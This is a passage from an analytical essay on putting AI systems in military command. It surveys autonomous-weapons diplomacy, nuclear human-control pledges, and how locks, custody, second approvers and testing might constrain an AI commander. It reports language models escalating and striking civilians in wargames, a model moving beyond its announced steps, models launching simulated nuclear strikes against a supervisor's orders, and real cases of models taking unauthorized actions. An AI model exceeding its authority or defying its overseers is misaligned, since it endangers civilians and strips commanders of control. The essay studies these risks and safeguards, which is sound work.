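Lushenko presents the results as evidence about AI in high-level military decisions, and argues that officers probably apply similar standards at every level of war. But the scenarios described ground-, air- or space-based technologies for tasks such as strikes and intelligence collection. Trust here meant expecting a technology to work reliably. An officer could trust a system in that sense without thinking it ought to be in charge, and could still refuse to take orders from it. AI has also improved a great deal since 2023, and officers' expectations may have changed with it.

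### Why earlier weapon bans are a poor model

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have taken encouragement from earlier bans on blinding laser weapons (1995), anti-personnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argue in *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021) that the campaigns for those bans are a poor model.

It is hard to specify which weapons a ban on autonomous weapons covers, because many kinds of weapon can be autonomous. An update can add autonomy to a drone that used to need a pilot, and the two versions may look identical from outside. A ban on landmines is easier to define because they are a distinct kind of object that inspectors can count and armies can destroy.

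Rosert and Sauer also question the argument that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians. Unlike landmines, software may eventually be able to do so, and an argument based on today's errors could then fail. They think campaigners would do better to argue that letting a machine decide who dies violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. They also favor a general duty to keep weapons under human control rather than a ban on one category of weapon.

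Such a duty would resemble nuclear command more than the landmine treaty. Nuclear states keep their weapons and promise that a person will decide whether to use them. In principle, governments could make the same kind of promise about AI command, although a ban on autonomous weapons might not cover an AI commander because it is software in a headquarters. The argument from dignity fits AI command less well. If an AI commander sends a human tank crew into a village, the crew still decides whom to shoot.

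In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022), Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that militaries create norms through practice, and they doubt that the important rules come from treaties. When a navy designs an air defense system, trains sailors to supervise it and uses it for decades, it also settles how much human control seems normal. By the time diplomats discuss the subject, many governments regard that amount as acceptable. For example, the exemption for supervised defensive systems in Directive 3000.09 made official policy of what crews of Aegis ships and Patriot batteries had long been doing.

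During the Iran campaign, American command staffs got used to approving targets that software had found and ranked. If other armies copy them, a quick approval may come to count as human control, and governments could keep their promises about human control without changing how their armies choose targets.

A widely shared horror of a weapon can still overturn an established practice. Armies used poison gas on a huge scale in the First World War, and in 1925 governments agreed to ban its use in war. The main armies in Europe largely avoided using it in battle in the Second World War, partly because they feared retaliation. Software that approves target lists has not produced anything like that horror, and much of the criticism after Minab was about old data and hurried commanders.

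### The talks in Geneva

From November 16 to 21, 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons. States had banned blinding lasers under the same UN treaty. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

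Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia delayed the agenda on the first day and rejected the word "negotiate" at the end. After an all-night session, the conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be legally binding. The talks will continue until 2028, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

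Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *The Guardian*, reports that the United States and Israel, like Russia, opposed a timetable for binding rules. The American government preferred to let each state impose its own controls in line with existing law. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) lists seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, that instead wanted to finish a treaty within a year.

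The outcome reflects the consensus rule more than the number of governments that want limits. A norm can spread even while powerful countries refuse to sign any agreement. In the early history of the nuclear taboo, too, most of the pressure came from states without the weapons, and the United States resisted.

States that want a treaty could also leave the consensus process, as supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s. That produced a treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty, which they had accepted for years, because they thought they might need mines to defend their borders. Any country that expected to be outnumbered would face the same pressure to abandon a ban on autonomous weapons.

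Even a successful treaty might have the same gap as Directive 3000.09. Unless the treaty includes rules about who may give orders, a government could sign it and still put software in charge of a brigade.

### What governments have promised

Governments have found it much easier to agree on nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects statements from seven nuclear-armed states, all of which endorse human control in some form. It does not include Israel or North Korea.

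Commitments to human control of nuclear weapons differ in wording, and the differences could matter. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. That covers the analysis and warnings that reach a leader as well as the launch. The 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi covers only the decision, so it would let software prepare the options and carry out the order. Britain has separately promised "human political control", which also meets the demand that the human who decides be a civilian.

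The United States has maintained its promise of human control over nuclear use through a change of president. The Trump administration repeated the promise in a May 2026 report for the conference that reviews the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, saying it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases". The same administration fought Anthropic over limits on autonomous weapons, so it evidently regards human control of nuclear use as a separate matter. This supports the objection that nuclear weapons are unique.

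China and Russia have made broader statements. China's November 2025 white paper on arms control says that people must bear the ultimate responsibility and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". Of all the statements, this comes closest to the argument about AI command, because it gives unauthorized action as the reason for human control and does not limit the point to nuclear weapons.

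This may not commit China to much. The quoted sentence does not define which systems are "relevant" or how much control is enough. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China called autonomous weapons unacceptable only if they could not be stopped once started. By that standard, a weapon with an off switch might count as under human control.

China's separate ban on AI leading its armed forces is better evidence that it would refuse an AI commander. Both positions probably owe more to politics than to feelings about machines. The Communist Party insists on commanding the army, and a machine that acts without orders threatens that control much as a disloyal general would. If that is the motive, it would apply to conventional forces as well as nuclear ones, and the nuclear taboo would explain little of China's position.

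Russia told the UN in December 2024 that it considers human control of weapons with AI "an important constraint", in an unofficial translation quoted by the Arms Control Association. It added that the person who decides to use force is responsible for the decision. This position, too, covers more than nuclear weapons. But in the same document Russia opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. The objection has some merit because the terms are vague, but states would normally define them through negotiations, and two years later Russia refused to negotiate.

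The signs of transfer on paper come from two governments whose promises outsiders can hardly check. Their statements still have some value. If a Chinese AI commander attacked without authority, other governments could quote the white paper back at Beijing, and Chinese officers who opposed such a system could cite it too.

### How firm the nuclear pledge is

The nuclear promises are also weaker than the broad agreement suggests. The Arms Control Association notes that states have not agreed on definitions of how they may use AI in nuclear operations, and that the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to enforce the principle. A government might gain something by breaking its promise.

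*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) examines one such incentive. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction in return. A leader could make the threat more believable by handing the decision to a computer that would act regardless of the consequences. Strategists compare this to a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, leaving only the other driver able to swerve.

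Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in Britain with an imaginary crisis in 2030. In the scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks Russian forces there with missiles or aircraft. Some respondents read that Putin would make the final decision, and others read that an AI system would launch automatically.

In the first study, of 800 members of the public, people who read about the automated system put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher and the chance of an accidental launch about 13 points higher. The share who strongly opposed a NATO attack rose from 10.9% to 20%. A second study, of about 1,060 people, used less dramatic wording. Automation again made the threat more believable, but its effect on support for a NATO attack was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

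In the third study, 117 members of Parliament put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39% whether or not the threat was automated, but they were still about nine points less likely to support an attack when it was. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, or may have thought an automated threat would be a better excuse for backing down. With so few respondents, the difference may also be partly due to chance.

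These results suggest a temptation but do not show that any leader would give in to it. Respondents were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on, and in a real crisis they might doubt it. A leader who switched on such a system would also give up personal control over whether his own country survived, which leaders are usually reluctant to do. The Soviet Union's semi-automatic system, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter, left the launch decision to a person. If its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker.

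Schwartz and Horowitz say that Russia, unlike the United States, China, Britain and France, had not pledged to keep humans in control. Russia has since moved closer to the others. In its report to the 2026 review conference, it says that human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. This describes what Russia says it already does and commits it to little in the future. A modern version of Dead Hand might fit the description, as long as an officer made the last decision.

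A public pledge does discourage leaders from using an automatic system to frighten an enemy, because they would have to announce the system and so openly break the pledge. The pledge is much weaker against a system meant only to guarantee retaliation, because a government can build one in secret.

The same incentive could lead a state to automate conventional forces, as Schwartz and Horowitz briefly suggest. A government might announce that an AI commander will sink any warship that crosses a certain line, so that its enemy cannot hope the government will lose its nerve. It would usually gain less than a nuclear power would from automating a nuclear threat, because a threat to sink a ship is already easier to believe than a threat to start a nuclear war. But it would also risk less, and no pledge like the nuclear one rules this out.

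## Fitting nuclear safeguards to an AI commander

An army could fit an AI commander with locks and require a second approver if its generals thought the protection was worth the delay. The delay would do more harm than it does in nuclear forces, because a conventional force in a major war may fire thousands of times a day.

### Locks and codes

The closest equivalent of a permissive action link would be a coded lock on every gun, missile launcher and drone, with officers holding the codes. The AI commander could order an attack, but no weapon would fire until an officer released its code.

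Suppose the force fires 5,000 times a day and an officer takes 30 seconds over each request. That is about 42 hours of work a day, which two officers on duty around the clock could barely cover if requests arrived evenly. If half the requests arrived within two hours, the force would need 11 officers during that time. An army can supply that many, but delay and jamming are bigger problems. Every shot would wait half a minute, which is too long when a missile is coming in, and an enemy could keep the codes from arriving by jamming the radio. Each officer working at that pace would also rule on 960 requests in an eight-hour shift, and would probably stop reading them closely.

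A code could cover more than one shot. If each of 200 batteries needed a new code every six hours, the force would use 800 codes a day, and the same two officers could spend over three minutes on each. A code could also work only for targets in a marked area. The AI commander in the earlier example, which may attack only east of a river, would then be unable to fire its weapons at the west bank. A separate device on each weapon would have to check the target's position, because a check inside the AI commander's own software might fail along with the rest of that software.

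Some nuclear specialists have imagined a similar arrangement for nuclear weapons. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, describes a president giving "overall blanket approval" to a strike option, after which autonomous systems already in the region hit their assigned targets without further approval. Vaddi was looking perhaps 30 years ahead and said no American nuclear delivery system works this way now. Chris McGuire, a former State Department expert on nuclear arms, would rule out fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future, partly because they might add little military value.

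A lock protects less when the approval to fire is wider. During the six hours of approval, the lock would stop a thief or a hacker without the code, but it would not stop the AI commander from firing inside the marked area. Locks that must be opened for each shot make more sense for the few conventional weapons that could start a larger war, such as missiles that can reach another country's capital or its nuclear forces. A force seldom needs to fire these weapons, so it would lose little by waiting for an officer's approval.

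### Custody and the default to stop

Separate custody of ammunition would not work in a war, since an artillery battery can fire off its supply in hours, but it could work during a standoff. If an AI commander were defending a group of unmanned ships, sailors on another vessel could control the long-range missiles and leave the AI only the defensive ones. The ships would then be slower to strike back if war came. American civilians lost custody of the atomic bombs as the bomber force got faster, and naval officers would probably press for the missiles to be handed over in the same way.

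An army could also put the AI commander's software in separate custody. An experiment suggests that whoever can change its instructions has a great deal of control over the force. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had a small language model (an AI system trained on text, like those behind chatbots) play eight countries in a 14-day wargame. When they added fewer than 50 words to its roughly 1,800-word instructions, telling it to write down ways to reduce risk before it acted, its average escalation score fell by 57%.

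If 50 words can make a model that much less aggressive, a different 50 might make it more aggressive. An army could require two people from a separate organization to approve any change to the instructions. This would do little to slow the army in battle, because nobody needs to rewrite the instructions thousands of times a day. The delay would do harm only when the enemy had found a weakness and the army was waiting for permission to fix it.

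The nuclear safeguard of stopping is harder to copy. Engineers can let a nuclear weapon fail because it harms nobody when it does nothing, but a brigade that does nothing in the middle of a retreat may be destroyed. For an AI commander, "stop" would have to mean something like launching no new attacks, continuing to defend the troops and handing command to a named officer. That officer would need a staff who had followed the battle closely enough to take over, and an army that kept such a staff would save less than it had hoped.

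The AI commander's authority could also expire at a set time unless headquarters renewed it. With a six-hour limit, an enemy could paralyze the force by jamming communications for six hours or less. With a one-week limit, jamming would achieve much less, but the AI commander might be following orders that were days out of date. The shorter the limit, the more of the "always" side the army would give up for the "never" side.

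### Language models in simulated crises

The two-person rule and screening depend on what people are like, so an army that wanted to copy them for an AI commander would need to know how AI systems behave when they can use force. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) put five language models in charge of imaginary countries in a wargame, which Elbaum and Panter adapted. All five models escalated, even from a peaceful start, and some occasionally used nuclear weapons.

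*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested something closer to conventional command. In each of 90 simulated air conflicts, one model played all six countries for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions for each country per turn from a list of 30. At least one country struck a purely civilian target, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, in about two-thirds of the simulations with Meta's LLaMA-3.1, a third with OpenAI's GPT-4o and a sixth with Google's Gemini-2.5.

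Those shares sound worse than they are, because a single simulation could include 252 actions. Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.9 civilian strikes per simulation, or about one for every 280 possible actions. Half the actions on the list were attacks, which Drinkall says may have encouraged aggression. The models are also old now, and no human officers played the same game for comparison. Even so, an army would soon remove a commander that hit civilian targets at that rate.

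In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that conceded something, even when it was losing.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 changed its behavior most with the situation. In games without a deadline, it used battlefield nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost to both rival models. When there was a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its games. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios themselves may explain part of the change. The possible effect of deadlines still matters because any AI commander would face them constantly.

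Payne's game also included accidents, in which it occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that player. These represented miscommunication, unauthorized action or technical failure, and at least one happened in 86% of the games. By Payne's account, GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser choice. Google's Gemini 3 Flash chose it deliberately once. A government whose AI commander attacked without authority would have the same problem as a player after an accident, because the enemy would see the attack without knowing it was unauthorized.

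The largest of these experiments had less alarming results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models what a government should do in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Varying the country and wording, and running each question five times, produced about 380,000 answers. In its answers on escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, though the models recommended threatening to use them 8% to 22% of the time.

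Much of the gap between the two studies' results probably comes from their design. Payne had models play a long contest to win, while Jensen and colleagues asked models single questions with five possible answers, including not escalating. An AI commander's job would be more like Payne's game because it would have a mission and an opponent, but a real army would also give it legal limits and reasons for restraint that the game left out.

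### Why a copy is not a second person

A human second approver would add about as much delay as an officer with a code. A second AI system could approve orders almost instantly, and the cheapest one to install would be another copy of the AI commander.

Suppose the AI commander gives a badly wrong order once in 1,000 times. If the approver makes mistakes equally often but independently, both will be wrong once in a million orders. If the approver is a copy that repeats 90% of the commander's mistakes, both will be wrong 900 times in a million, only slightly better than the 1,000 with no approver.

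Copies sometimes disagree. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, all five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation questions. But a language model produces its answers partly at random, and the researchers also shuffled the options each time. A second run can catch a mistake that came from chance but is much less likely to catch one that came from training. In Drinkall's simulations, the risk of a civilian strike depended mainly on which model was used and hardly at all on where the war was, so a second copy of LLaMA-3.1 would have had the same leaning.

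An army could run five copies of the AI and call in an officer whenever they disagreed. On those escalation questions, the officer would have had to step in 57% of the time. The copies would presumably disagree less often on routine battlefield decisions. However, agreement would be weak evidence that a decision was sound. The model with the most consistent answers on escalation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recommended using nuclear weapons more often than any other model.

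A rival company's model would make a better approver. When Jensen and colleagues compared the eight models in pairs, the models in 27 of the 28 pairs differed significantly in their patterns of answers on escalation. No pair differed significantly on whether a country should build nuclear weapons, where nearly every answer was no. So the army would have to measure how independent two models were on the decisions it cared about, and someone would still have to settle their disagreements.

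Requiring two officers to agree also protects against plots in a way that requiring two copies of an AI commander to agree doesn't. An officer who wants to launch without orders has to approach a colleague, who may refuse and report it. The colleague has reasons to refuse, including a conscience, a career and perhaps a family near the likely targets. A second copy of the AI has no separate life to give it reasons of its own.

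### Why testing is not screening

In some ways, engineers can test a model much more thoroughly than anyone can screen an officer. They can put it through the same simulated crisis 10,000 times, change one detail and repeat the test, then install an exact copy of the model in every headquarters.

But screening assumes that a steady person will stay fairly steady in a new situation, and that assumption is weaker for language models. GPT-5.2 recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' test, but used battlefield nuclear weapons in 64% of its games in Payne's. In a third experiment, it launched a nuclear strike in 93% to 100% of runs. An army that ran only one of these tests would have misjudged the model.

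The third experiment, in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), gave nine models the last move in a board game in which only their side had nuclear weapons and the other side could not retaliate. The instructions were to win and did not mention civilians. When its side was already winning easily, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese runs. Five of the other models launched nearly every time in either language.

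This was a deliberately amoral game with one decision, so the launch rates are little guide to a real war. The effect of language matters more. In a follow-up with the same English instructions, asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason in Japanese instead of English cut launches from 93% to 37%. If Japan and the United States shared an AI commander, testing it in one language might not show how it would behave in the other.

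A good record in small decisions may also be a poor guide to large ones, even though commanders commonly use such records to decide whom to trust. In Payne's games, Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84% of the time when the stakes were low. When it was choosing steps at the nuclear level, 60% to 70% of its moves went further than it had announced. This doesn't show that it would deceive its own superiors, since deceiving an enemy is normal in war.

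Elbaum and Panter mainly argue that testing can lead to improvements. Besides changing the instructions, they reduced the randomness of the model's answers, which cut escalation by up to 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their evidence comes from ten runs of each version of a single small model. They did not measure whether the imaginary countries achieved their goals, and a model that escalates less might also lose more battles.

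An AI commander that failed a test would also be harder to replace than a missile officer. When the Air Force decertified 92 missile officers in 2014, others could take their shifts. But if testers found a serious fault in an AI commander, every unit that used it would lose its commander on the same day. During a war, the testers would be under great pressure to play down the fault.

### Misuse that looks like ordinary orders

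All these safeguards work best against an act that stands out. A nuclear launch stands out because crews go their whole careers without launching. An AI commander would have lawful authority to order attacks routinely, and it could misuse that authority through orders that looked like its legitimate ones.

Suppose a government's orders say that it wants an enemy army to withdraw so that peace talks can begin. The government also authorizes its AI commander to destroy bridges that carry enemy supplies. Over three days, the AI commander has 14 bridges bombed. Each one carried supplies, each attack had a valid code, and an officer who saw the requests one at a time approved them all. The enemy army can no longer withdraw, and the planned talks collapse.

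No single attack broke a rule, but together they defeated the purpose of the orders. A human general who knew that purpose and ordered these attacks anyway would have exceeded his authority, and the same should hold for the AI commander. If nobody had told it about the talks, the government would be at fault. A lock could not distinguish the two cases, because it only checks whether the code is right. Presidents who pre-delegated nuclear authority had a similar problem with their commanders.

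Drinkall's simulations suggest that the change could be gradual. The models regularly attacked places that serve both soldiers and civilians, such as bridges, ports and power stations, which can be lawful targets. Across attacks on both these and purely civilian places, expected civilian deaths per attack rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These estimates are rough, but the trend appeared in all three models.

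Tests for unauthorized action may miss this kind of misuse. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, fails an agent that treats silence or a pending request as consent, or that makes a final decision without the confirmation it needs. These rules are sensible for a system that has to ask permission, but an AI commander with standing authority could bomb a bridge without asking, so it could pass the test and still ruin the peace talks.

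Limits on totals would help more. For example, the AI commander might need a general's approval to destroy more than three bridges in a day. That would slow very few attacks, but someone would have to decide in advance which kinds of target to limit, and a limit on bridges would not protect power stations. An officer could instead review the whole pattern of attacks every six hours. This would help only if the officer understood the campaign without relying on the AI commander's summary, and misuse could continue for up to six hours before anyone saw it.

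### Setting limits beforehand

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should concentrate on giving machines better orders instead of supervising each action. It argues that the usual standard, "meaningful human control", assumes machines that can do little alone and people who manage every detail. The paper proposes that people direct machines through mission command, with orders that state both the purpose and the acceptable risk. Australian military doctrine, which the paper draws on, gives commanders responsibility and accountability, so they would still be answerable for work they delegated to machines.

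This approach addresses the right problem in the example of the bridges, because it makes the purpose part of the order. But mission command relies on trust, which Australian doctrine describes as a shared confidence that depends on competence at the task. Nuclear safeguards exist so that nobody has to trust a single crew or officer that far. Hepworth and colleagues answer "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command. Until an army can show that an AI commander understands purposes as well as a good officer does, using mission command would mean relying on the understanding it most needs to check.

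In an earlier chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes doing the checking beforehand, through an "advance control directive". This would record what an autonomous system may do when events move too fast for people to follow, or so slowly that nobody can keep paying attention. It resembles an advance care directive in medicine, which records what treatment a person wants if they later become unable to decide.

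Before signing the directive, the signers would work with the system in simulations, exercises and trials. Engineers would slow down a fast system, such as one that answers cyber attacks, so that people could go through each decision and its reasoning, and speed up a slow one, such as a submarine on a months-long patrol. The signers would have to be confident that the system could identify legitimate targets, and they would be accountable for using it.

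This is close to pre-delegation, with a machine in place of the general. Rehearsals would help officials find the gaps in their instructions. For a naval standoff, a directive might let the AI commander shoot down incoming missiles but require a government order before it struck an airfield. This rule is easy to state and fairly easy to build into a lock.

The comparison with medicine is weaker in other ways. A patient who signs a directive bears the consequences, but the people most at risk from a military directive are soldiers and civilians who never saw it. Patients also get illnesses they did not foresee when they signed, and wars are less predictable than illnesses. Devitt accepts that people are not morally responsible for outcomes they could not have foreseen. If so, the signers of a directive would be responsible for the dangers they had rehearsed, but perhaps nobody would be responsible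 for the bridges. Devitt offers the directive as a method and leaves the limits for each deployment to be worked out.

### Models that exceed their instructions

The case for any of these measures depends on how likely an AI commander is to go beyond its orders. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which some of the 12 language models tested carried out simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), a research survey, reports that the study ran 14,400 simulations and found that stronger reasoning often made such behavior more likely. This shows that models can disobey a direct order about force, but because the simulations were designed to elicit disobedience, they give little evidence of how often it would occur.

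Models have also exceeded their instructions outside simulations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from the company's testing and everyday work, some involving American government websites. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than security incidents it reported earlier that year. Reuters (September 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI held back a new model after internal safety tests, and that the model had trouble staying within authorized tasks.

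These incidents may give armed forces a new reason for negative control. Companies have already accepted delays because of such problems, despite fierce competition. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company temporarily stopped some training and cybersecurity tests. If developers sometimes stop work because a model exceeds its instructions, generals have good reason to take the danger seriously.

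The incidents involved general-purpose models with wide access to computers, so they may apply less to a military system with a narrower job. They are still relevant because the Pentagon buys general-purpose models from the same companies, and Claude was part of the targeting system in the Iran campaign. The companies' pauses are a weak guide to what an army would do, because an army that stops its AI commander in battle may lose soldiers, not just the time and money a company loses when it stops work for two weeks.

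Good performance could gradually reduce the caution. Lushenko found that officers' trust in military AI depended much more on civilian deaths than on autonomy, so an AI commander that fought well and killed few civilians would probably earn many officers' trust. Engineers would also fix the faults they found, and each new version would make old incidents seem less relevant.

An AI commander's clean record would be weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. A commander that made an unauthorized attack every ten days on average would still have about a 5% chance of fighting for 30 days without one. To be equally confident that the true rate was below one a year, its army would need about three years of war without an unauthorized attack. Even that calculation assumes that attacks would happen independently and that conditions would stay the same.

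Conditions would change most when an unauthorized attack would do the most harm, such as during a ceasefire or a standoff. After a month of heavy fighting, an AI commander would have had thousands of chances to show that it can hit the right targets, but perhaps none to show that it can hold fire in those situations. The pressure to drop the checks would still come mainly from the fighting, because soldiers under fire might be waiting for an authorization code.
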